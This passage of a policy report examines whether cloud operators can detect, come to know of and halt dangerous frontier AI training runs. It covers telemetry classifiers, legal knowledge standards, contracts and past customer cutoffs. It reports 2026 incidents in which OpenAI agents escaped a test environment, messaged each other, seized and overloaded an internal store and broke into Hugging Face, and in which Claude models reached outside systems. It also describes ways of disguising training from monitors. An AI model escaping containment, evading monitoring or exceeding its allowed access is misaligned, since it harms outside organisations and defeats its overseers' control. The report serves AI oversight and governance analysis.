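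| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, about 117 chip-hours | Training or anything else | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.1% of non-training samples |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one chip, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy on language models the software had not seen |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip, with one small model | Declared work or anything else | Flagged at least 99.9% of training samples, with false alarms on 0.6% of inference samples |

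These results suggest that an operator could usually recognize an honest customer's training within a minute. However, the largest experiment used only eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Training may well be easier to recognize at that scale, because chips that train together have to communicate in distinctive ways. When Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise training spread over several chips, they still detected at least 99.6% of it.

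Disguise worked better on single chips. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the software caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. But the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, a heavy penalty for a lab spending billions of dollars on computing.

Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high if operators had to report suspicious customers to a regulator. That error rate would be a serious problem for a system that automatically reported thousands of customers. It matters less when an operator has only a few customers with clusters large enough for frontier training, because the operator can call them and ask.

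For some of those customers, the operator doesn't need a classifier. CoreWeave, for example, already knows it is selling OpenAI capacity for training. Classification would be more useful where a lab has said a cluster only serves users, or where an operator wants to know how much of a mixed cluster's work is training. Kimpson's method suits a cluster that is supposed to run only inference. In a test, it detected all 188 short periods of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds. But it needs recordings of the declared work that contain no training. Otherwise, the software can learn to treat training as normal and miss it without any sign of a problem.

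Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces these attempts through inference, which a lab can run on separate chips from the ones that update the weights. A classifier could easily mistake the inference chips for ones that serve users. An operator that excluded everything resembling inference from its estimate would then underestimate the training run's size.

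Heim and colleagues (2024) mention reinforcement learning only as a way of refining an already trained model. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included it among their training workloads. Network traffic might offer some clues, since the chips that produce the model's attempts at tasks periodically need fresh copies of the weights and don't have to answer requests from outside users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests also watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory, which might become practical within three years. This method might even detect the chips that only produce attempts, because their copies of the weights change whenever the lab refreshes them.

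### Bare metal, encryption and confidential computing

An operator sees less when it rents out bare metal, as CoreWeave does for OpenAI. In many cloud services, the operator runs its own software underneath the customer's and can take measurements from there. Bare metal has no such layer, so the operator may need the customer's help to get readings from the chips. It would also have to trust those readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that someone who controls a machine's software can forge its readings or replay old ones.

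The operator still controls the network and the power supply, so it can measure both from outside the machines. Jiang and colleagues' software, for example, needs only the switches' records and the layout of the servers. A bare-metal operator therefore loses much of the detail about individual chips but can still see a job's size and which machines are running it.

Encryption hides the contents of a customer's files and messages, but an operator can usually still see which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they send. Jiang and colleagues rely on this information.

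A chip normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it, so ordinary encryption does not protect the data during processing. Confidential computing does, by keeping the code and data in a protected part of the hardware, a "trusted execution environment", which is designed so that even the operator's own administrators cannot read them. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do server processors from AMD and Intel. It protects a lab from theft and from competitors who might try to see its work, but it also prevents the operator from inspecting a suspicious run, even in an emergency.

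The same technology could let a lab prove something about a run without revealing the rest. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a lab has tested its model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The two companies agree on a testing program, and the lab loads it into the protected area along with the model. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program releases only the test score. The operator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program, and can then trust the score without seeing the model's weights. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might also prove that it did or did not use a particular dataset in training.

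A proof of a test score is of little use if the lab tested some other model, so the lab would also need to link the tested model to the run, perhaps by fingerprinting the checkpoints as it saves them. Proving that a run did not use a particular dataset would be harder, because the proof would have to account for all the data that went into the run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. One method they cite for checking training data still requires the lab to show sensitive data to the checker.

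The operator also can't produce such a proof without the lab's cooperation. An operator that wants one would do best to ask before it signs the contract, while it can still decline the order.

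## From knowing the scale to knowing of the danger

A large training run is not wrong in itself, and labs announce their biggest ones with pride. To blame an operator for a dangerous run, a critic has to show that the operator knew or should have known about the danger, not just the size.

### Four kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is knowing that some customers will cause harm without knowing which. An operator has it if its managers believe that one of the frontier runs of the next few years will produce a model its makers can't control.

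Specific knowledge means knowing which run is dangerous and what the danger is. Suppose a safety researcher at a lab sends the operator test results for the model now training on its largest cluster. The results show that the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and in an attached memo the lab tells staff to drop the planned safeguards and continue training. Once the operator confirms that the documents are genuine, it knows that this run is dangerous.

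If the researcher's message sat unread in a support queue for a month, the operator did not know of the danger but should have. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, and they treat a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have found out.

Wilful blindness is worse than carelessness. A company is wilfully blind if it strongly suspects something and takes steps to avoid confirming it. Suppose a technician tells her manager that a cluster rented only for inference seems to be training a model, and he tells her to switch off the software that detected this. He can truthfully say later that nobody at the company was sure, but his ignorance hardly excuses him because he arranged it. An operator that never installed such software may have been careless, but it wasn't trying to avoid confirming a suspicion.

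### Two suppliers that knew of misuse

In two recent cases, the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of companies that kept serving customers despite knowing that some were misusing the service.

The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which an ISIS gunman killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and had done too little about it.

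The Court agreed that the family had adequately alleged general knowledge, but unanimously held that the companies would be liable only if they had also taken part in the attack consciously and culpably. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a company that helps only slightly must know more before a court can infer that it meant to take part. The platforms had treated ISIS like any of their billion other users, and the family did not claim that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court also found no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers after discovering illegal use, though it left open that such a duty might exist in other situations.

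The supplier had more detailed knowledge in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 25, 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. The labels pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for illegal copying, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying identified. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

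The Court reversed the judgment. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copying only if it intended its service for that use, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the copying and failed to stop it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority's rule too narrow. In her view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable for helping with the shooting even without wanting it. Cox would not be liable under this test because it knew only which connection people had used, and hundreds of people could share a connection in a coffee shop or a university dormitory.

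An operator such as CoreWeave, with its long contracts and reserved clusters, is much closer to its customers than either company. Courts consider how much a supplier helped, for how long, and its relationship with the wrongdoer, and all three would count against an operator that specifically knew of a wrong. The Taamneh opinion discusses an older case in which a court held Linda Hamilton liable for a murder that a burglar committed during a break-in. She was not there, but she had systematically laundered the goods he stole. An operator with only general knowledge is very different from Hamilton because most of what it supports is lawful, and it would probably win, as Twitter did.

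Both decisions interpret specific laws, one on terrorism and one on copyright, and both concern helping with someone else's wrongdoing. They don't settle whether a court could find an operator negligent.

### Why the law asks for more

Moral responsibility can begin well before legal liability. Sotomayor imagined a customer who asks a shop for a new internet connection because a more scrupulous provider has cut him off after years of piracy. She wrote that the seller would not be liable under the majority's rule. Most people would still think the seller had done something wrong.

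Courts have reasons to leave this gap. The threat of ruinous damages would push suppliers to drop any customer who attracted a complaint, even an innocent one. In Taamneh, the Court also worried that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world. Managers deciding whether to help one customer can weigh the facts of that case without setting a rule for everyone else.

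A claim of aiding a wrong also requires that somebody has committed one. If a lab trains a model recklessly and by luck nobody gets hurt, there may be nothing to sue over. Any moral duty to act arises before the harm, so an operator could be wrong to do nothing even if it faces no legal liability.

### The labs' own warnings

Some critics would say that operators already know enough, because their customers have told them. In its share prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also told investors that its models might operate outside its intended controls, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity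 at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, 2026, *How do you price the end of the world?*).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic, so they almost certainly know about this. A supplier normally takes such a statement from a customer very seriously. If a farmer told a fertilizer dealer that his project had a one in ten chance of leveling the town, the dealer would refuse to make the next delivery, even without knowing when the disaster might happen.

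The usual reply is that a general warning doesn't show which runs are dangerous. Amodei's estimate covers the whole industry over many years, and the chance that any particular run causes a catastrophe must be far smaller. If the warning justified halting one run, it would justify halting all of them, including runs that only make a chatbot better at arithmetic. Some people would accept that and say that nobody should rent computers to frontier labs. But their argument applies equally to chip suppliers such as Nvidia, whose managers have access to the same prospectuses as CoreWeave's.

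The warning is also a poor guide to the danger of any one run, since a prospectus lists even remote risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which he took as a sign that the company was playing down the danger. The vagueness is therefore not evidence that the danger is small. An operator looking for reassurance could point to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which says that the company must balance investors' interests against the responsible development of AI.

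The reply shows that these warnings are a weak reason to halt a particular run but a good reason to find out more about it. Cox's general knowledge was about stolen songs, but when the possible harm is a catastrophe, even a small chance that it will come from an operator's own machines is reason to ask a few questions.

### Is a bigger run a more dangerous one?

Operators can measure the size of a training run better than anything else about it, so size would be a convenient warning sign. It has some merit as one, because models that took more computing to train have generally been more capable, and a model has to be capable to do most of the things people fear. The European Union's threshold for "systemic risk" relies on this connection.

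In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same barrier and given up. This suggests that danger grows with capability, although the newer models could have been more capable for reasons other than size.

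The same incident shows how little one can tell about two frontier models from their size. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release. That model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other copies, among other things. A cloud operator hosting both training runs could have measured their similar size and learned nothing about this difference. This is only one comparison, however, and "scale" could mean the size of the model rather than the computing used to train it.

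In Taamneh, the Court cited a 1943 decision about a distributor that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. The quantity was suspicious because a legitimate medical practice needs only a limited amount. Frontier computing has no such limit, so a lab that orders three times as much as last year may just be keeping up with its rivals. But if a company with no known products or researchers ordered 50,000 chips, its cloud operator would have good reason to wonder why.

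Small runs can be dangerous too. Someone could download an existing model and train it further on virology papers with a tiny fraction of the computing originally used to train it, and the run would fall below any size threshold. An operator can reasonably use size to decide which customers to question first, but size alone doesn't show that a large run is dangerous or that a small one is safe.

### Who noticed the escapes of 2026

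The Hugging Face incident and its prelude are the best test so far of who notices when something goes wrong. OpenAI was running its models as agents, which used software tools to work through tasks on their own. It blocked many of them from the internet but let them fetch approved software from an internal store. The agents exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

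| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | During training runs, tried to get around the block, left each other messages in the store, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store during a hacking test | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
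| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI's monitoring; staff took the store offline, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own detection software |
| July 19–20 | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An OpenAI monitoring tool; staff made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruder was their own model.

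No operator appears to be on record as having noticed any of this while it was happening. The cloud company mentioned most in the published accounts is Modal, which rents out computing for AI work. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password, and the agents used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the agents had not broken into Modal's own platform. A statement by Modal describes the customer's mistake but not when Modal learned of it. Modal was hosting a customer's application, not training the OpenAI models, so its case does not directly test what a training operator would see.

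Anthropic's case went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about whether the environment was connected to the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports that none of the three organizations had noticed either.

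The labs' own staff missed or misread these events with full access to the logs, so it would be unfair to say that an operator should have discovered them from its telemetry. Even an operator that logged a connection to Hugging Face would have had little reason to find it odd, because OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer. So before July 21, an operator hosting these models probably lacked even constructive knowledge.

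That changed when OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the attack. By its own account, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family by July 23, and it stopped all training and inference related to the model on July 25. For several days, then, any operator that rented machines to OpenAI could have known that its customer's model had broken out of containment and might still be running. The operator would not have known whether the model was on its own cluster, but it could have asked OpenAI.

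### When to ask, and what to ask for

Asking a customer a question takes an operator very little effort, while halting a run could cost the customer millions of dollars. An operator should therefore be willing to ask on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop a run. When an order is large enough for frontier training, the labs' warnings are reason enough to ask a few standard questions before signing, even without any sign of trouble. Banks similarly ask a new customer where a very large deposit came from.

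During the run, an operator should ask again if a specific warning sign appears. It might find training on a cluster that the customer rented for inference, or a very large data transfer that nobody has explained. A lab employee might contact it, or another operator might have turned the customer away. An operator that sees such a sign and chooses not to find out more is approaching wilful blindness.

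It can learn a good deal without opening any customer files. An operator can review its own business records, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it looked into how an Israeli military customer was using its cloud. It can also ask the lab:

- what it is training, roughly how much computing it plans to use, and whether agents in the run can reach the internet;
- which dangerous abilities it will test for, at what points in the run, and what result would make it stop;
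- who at the lab can stop the run at three in the morning, and how to reach that person;
- how soon it will tell the operator if a model gets out of its test environment.

Labs may be reluctant to send test results to Google or Microsoft, which compete with them. An outside evaluator could read the results and tell the operator only whether the lab had run the tests it promised and stayed within its own limits. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic already plans to embed evaluators in the company, so the extra work might be small. A lab's refusal would give the operator a reason to look harder at its next order, though it would not prove that a run was dangerous.

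If specific knowledge can make a supplier liable, its lawyers may advise it not to ask. The majority's rule in Cox removes that incentive in copyright cases, since knowledge alone no longer creates liability. But as Sotomayor complained, the rule also removes much of a supplier's incentive to act on what it learns. Neither incentive changes what a decent operator should do when the possible harm is this large.

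A lab can also give an honest answer that is wrong. If an operator had asked Anthropic in June whether any of its models had got out of a test environment, the staff would presumably have said no. The operator would have done better to ask who was reading the test logs, and how soon after each test.

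## How an operator can stop a run, and what holds it back

An operator with good evidence that a lab's training run is dangerous can almost certainly stop it, because the operator controls the machines. But its contract with the lab may not give it the right to do so. Even if it does, the operator may depend so heavily on the lab's money that its managers would hesitate.

### Switching off a cluster

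An operator can disable a lab's account so that its engineers can no longer log in or start new work. In many cloud services, the operator's software can stop the machines at the same time. On bare metal, where the operator has no software running underneath the lab's, a job that has already started might keep going. The operator would then have to turn off the servers through the small management processors that most of them contain, or send someone to the racks to do it by hand.

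The operator can also cut network connections, and the effect depends on which ones it cuts. A cluster has outside links and a much faster internal network between the chips. If the training data is already on site, a run can continue without the outside links, but the lab can't copy anything out and agents in the run can't reach the internet. Cutting the internal network stops the run almost immediately, because the chips can't finish a training step without exchanging results.

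Cutting power to a set of racks stops everything running on them, including unrelated work. A careful operator would do it in stages, because a large, sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia led data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid almost at once, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing could eventually draw more than six times as much power.

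Whatever method it uses, the operator has to cut off enough machines to stop the run. Parts fail so often in a large cluster that labs keep spare servers and write software that drops a broken one, reloads the last checkpoint and resumes training. The software would handle the loss of a few racks like any ordinary fault. At a site split between companies, such as Lake Mariner, the owner of the buildings could presumably cut the power and Fluidstack could shut down the machines, but the company that owns the racks may be unable to do either.

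### What the lab keeps

None of these methods destroys a saved checkpoint. The chips lose whatever is in their memory when the power goes off, but files in storage remain. If the lab saves a checkpoint every hour, a halt erases at most an hour of training.

Losing an hour's work is a small loss for a lab. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in the spring of 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or a little over $5 per chip-hour. At that price, an hour's work on 100,000 chips is worth about half a million dollars. The lab loses much more from going days or weeks without a cluster to resume on.

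A lab whose only copy of a training checkpoint is in the operator's storage can't resume anywhere until the operator restores its access. But the lab can quickly copy the checkpoint to another site. A checkpoint commonly needs around 14 bytes for each of the model's weights, because it includes the running averages that the software uses to calculate the next adjustment. For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to 14 terabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. An operator that gives a few hours' notice of a halt should therefore assume that the lab will have a copy elsewhere before the halt begins. To keep the model where it is, the operator has to cut the outside links before telling the lab.

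How much a halt achieves also depends on the danger. If agents in the run are breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's were in July, switching off the machines they run on stops them at once, and a surviving checkpoint hardly matters for the moment. If the danger is that the lab will finish a model that could design a pathogen, a halt only delays the model, unless the lab changes its plans or cannot find another cluster. If the lab has already copied the finished weights elsewhere, a halt does not affect the copies.

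### The lab's own switch

A lab can stop its own work much more precisely than an operator can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including models' attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of how it handles models from training to release, makes the same promise. If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop producing output.

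OpenAI recently needed a faster way to stop a run. On September 20, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had announced that it would halt any flagged process that staff could not clear within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. So either the rule did not yet cover this job or it didn't work as intended. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

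During those two and a half hours, OpenAI had an alert, full access to the logs and a person looking at them. A cloud operator would start with much less information and would probably want to call the lab and its own lawyers before acting. Although it might be able to cut the power in seconds, deciding to do so could take most of a day.

Control Room stops output, which would soon stall a reinforcement learning run because the model would have no new attempts to learn from. But in the basic form of training, the model only predicts text that already exists, so OpenAI would presumably need another way to stop such a run. An operator can stop either kind by cutting the internal network or the power.

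The lab's switch also works only if the lab chooses to use it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert about the hacking test and let the test continue. An operator's cruder methods are most useful when a lab cannot stop a run or doesn't want to.

### What the contract allows

In Computer Weekly's *Cutting the cord*, the technology lawyer Emma Wright argues that a supplier that wants to drop a customer on moral grounds effectively needs a contract term describing when it may do so. Even with a term giving it "absolute discretion", the supplier would still have to act reasonably. Another lawyer, Sharon D'Silva, thinks the least risky route is termination for convenience, which means ending the contract after a notice period without giving a reason. Otherwise, the supplier can argue that the customer has committed a serious breach and cannot put it right. That argument depends on whether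 the contract requires the customer to follow the supplier's policies and treats breaking them as serious, and the customer can sue if the supplier gets this wrong.

CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) requires customers to follow an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, and treats any violation of the policy as a breach of contract. If a customer's use of reserved machines "materially violates" the terms, CoreWeave may suspend the machines immediately, without waiting for the customer to fix the problem. It may also cancel the order by written notice, effective on the last day of the month in which the violation occurred. CoreWeave then refunds the rest of the term, after deducting a charge for the earlier months at on-demand rates.

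The terms also allow CoreWeave to read any information it reasonably believes it needs to investigate a violation or protect public safety. So CoreWeave has the power to investigate a small customer's suspicious job and stop it the same day.

An acceptable use policy is less helpful for stopping a run that is merely reckless. Amazon's policy prohibits, among other things, illegal activity, incitement to violence, the sexual exploitation of children, attacks on other people's computer systems and bulk unsolicited email. Training a very capable model without proper safeguards doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would violate the policy if the agents launched it from Amazon's machines. Under a policy like this, an operator has a much stronger right to act on what a model has done than on what it might become able to do.

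The largest labs also negotiate their own contracts, so an operator's public terms may not apply to them. A lab about to spend billions of dollars on a cluster and plan its next model around it will probably resist any clause that lets the operator switch the cluster off on suspicion.

Termination for convenience avoids disputes about who broke which rule, but it is slow. A 90-day training run that began on the day the operator gave 90 days' notice could still finish. Lawyers' advice on reducing the risk of a lawsuit also conflicts with the purpose of a halt. In *Cutting the cord*, Eitan Jankelewitz suggests phasing out the service gradually and helping the customer move to a replacement. That is sensible when the customer is only an embarrassment to the operator, but if the run is dangerous, it would help the customer continue it elsewhere.

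The checkpoint is another legal problem, because CoreWeave's terms say that customers own all the data they create on its machines. Customers are also responsible for exporting whatever they want to keep before their account closes. If an operator suspended a lab without warning and then refused to hand over the checkpoint, the lab would probably go to court to get it back. The terms also limit CoreWeave's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For a lab that pays $3 billion a year, the limit would be $3 billion.

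### What a halt would cost the operator

An operator that is legally free to halt a run may still be unable to afford it. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave depend heavily on a few labs, and so does SpaceX. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December. If SpaceX halted all that capacity and had to give up the fees, it would lose more than $4 million an hour. Udinmwen reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned its engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips that Anthropic and Google would pay to rent.

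Debt makes the dependence worse. A neocloud must buy chips long before it receives most of the rent, so it borrows, and lenders agree largely because a lab has committed to years of payments. In July 2025, for example, CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI's service and OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave would still owe the interest. Depending on the terms, its lenders might also be able to demand early repayment. At a site where lenders are still releasing money in stages, as they are for Anthropic's Google-designed chips, a halt could leave the later racks without funding.

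A neocloud could find it difficult to borrow elsewhere. Musk wrote in the autumn of 2026 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with little revenue outside AI data centers. He may have exaggerated, because he was promoting SpaceX, which also has rockets and satellites, as a safer borrower than the neoclouds. But even a less severe credit shortage would make a neocloud's managers very reluctant to lose their biggest contract.

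Amazon, Microsoft and Google could survive the loss of a lab's business much more easily. But all three own shares in Anthropic, so halting its main training run would reduce the value of their investment. Wright points out that using a broad right to terminate would also damage a dominant cloud company's reputation with other customers. A bank or hospital that read about the halt might worry that its own service could be cut off.

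During a chip shortage, however, an operator that drops a lab has a good chance of renting the machines to somebody else, so it could lose much less than the contract's full value. In June 2026, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX was trying to show that it did not depend on Anthropic, because a company has to publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. The rent has more than doubled since then, though, and few customers could take on $3.1 billion of computing a month.

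### The SpaceX and Anthropic agreement

Elon Musk is the most prominent operator to have publicly reserved the right to take computing power away from a lab on safety grounds. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was renting all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that Musk's AI company had built to train Grok. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the posts in which Musk explained his change of mind. He said he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed by what they were doing to make their Claude models good for humanity. But he also said his company SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

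It isn't clear that the contract contains any such right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it was not in the press release. According to SpaceX's prospectus two weeks later, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The passage describing the deal, which Willison also quotes, contains nothing about harm. SpaceX argued to the regulator that it didn't have to publish the agreements themselves.

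If the right exists in roughly Musk's words, it applies to "actions", so it would probably not cover a training run that was dangerous only because of what the model might do later. It also doesn't specify how much harm is enough, what evidence SpaceX would need or who would judge. Willison presumed that Musk would decide this himself, and called it a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He worried mainly that Musk "can change his mind", and less about the wording. A clause that named verifiable events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, would be more useful to SpaceX and less alarming for Anthropic.

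SpaceX also trains Grok, which competes with Claude. In late May, Musk said he had asked for a short lease and had warned Anthropic that "if compute gets super tight", SpaceX might need the machines back. He promised a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. So if SpaceX accused Claude of harming humanity, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that Musk only wanted the machines back, even if the accusation was true.

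The companies extended the agreement over the summer and autumn. The table compares the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus with those in Anthropic's, using dates Cape Fear Advisors worked out from the two documents.

| Prospectus | Monthly payment | When either company may first give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
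| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

As of early December 2026, neither company can give notice yet. If 90 days' notice is the only way out, SpaceX has to keep supplying Anthropic until at least April, whatever it learns in the meantime. SpaceX might be able to act sooner if the agreements let it suspend a customer for breaking its rules, as CoreWeave's public terms do, or if they contain the right that Musk described. Only someone who has read the agreements would know whether they include either provision.

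Reclaiming Colossus 1 might not have stopped any training. The Next Web reports that Anthropic immediately used the new capacity to raise paying customers' usage limits for Claude. According to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026), Anthropic's shortages had been worst when Europe and America were both at work. Both facts suggest that Anthropic wanted the machines mainly for inference. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds that communication delays and mismatched chips had made it hard for SpaceX to combine Colossus 1 with its other sites. This would seriously hinder a training run spread over several sites, but matter much less for answering users' questions.

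This evidence is indirect and dates from the first weeks of the deal. Anthropic now rents much more capacity from SpaceX, including part of Colossus II, where SpaceX trains Grok. Anthropic could be training models there too. But a halt in the summer would mostly have affected Claude users, and Anthropic's training runs would have continued at Amazon, Google or elsewhere.

### Three customers that operators cut off

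Three cases show how operators cut off customers in practice. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, four days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Amazon had good evidence that Parler was breaking Amazon's rules. It told Parler by email that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that clearly encouraged violence, and that Parler's plan to moderate such posts with volunteers would not work. It gave Parler a little over a day's notice.

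Amazon suspended the whole account, which took the site offline, but promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move. Parler sued, arguing partly that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She noted that another part of the agreement let Amazon suspend or terminate service immediately if a customer was in breach. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller hosting company, SkySilk, after about five weeks offline.

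Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to review its business records. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli defense ministry, including cybersecurity.

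By then, most of what Microsoft might have wanted to stop had probably left its servers. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the August story, and that intelligence sources expected them to go to Amazon. Microsoft took seven weeks to decide, which is quick for a legal investigation but would give a lab ample time to copy a checkpoint.

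The third case was apparently an accident. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that runs other developers' applications and has about 3 million users. Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), says Google had not contacted the company beforehand. An automated action had hit many accounts at once, and Railway described its suspension as incorrect. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) notes that Google had not publicly explained what the system was looking for, so it is hard to tell what Google knew or believed.

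Google restored Railway's access in under 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Every machine that Railway rented from Google had stopped, and the disks were inaccessible. After access came back, all the disks took almost an hour and a half to recover, and the network took about three hours. Applications that Railway was running at Amazon and on its own hardware also became unreachable, because the software that directed traffic to them was on Google's machines. Railway's customers could not get their database backups during the outage. Railway went back to Google but plans to use it only as a backup, and one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

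A mistaken halt could do the same kind of damage to a lab. If the software that coordinates the lab's work runs at one operator, cutting off that operator's machines could interrupt training at several others. If the only checkpoints are there too, the lab could not resume anywhere until it regained access to its storage. An operator that is unsure of its evidence therefore has good reason to cut the outside links or pause one cluster before suspending a whole account.

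Amazon and Microsoft acted largely on evidence from outside their own measurements. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and journalists had found out about the phone recordings. Only Google acted on something it seems to have detected itself, and by Railway's account its automated system made a mistake. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but they fit with how little an operator can learn about danger from telemetry.

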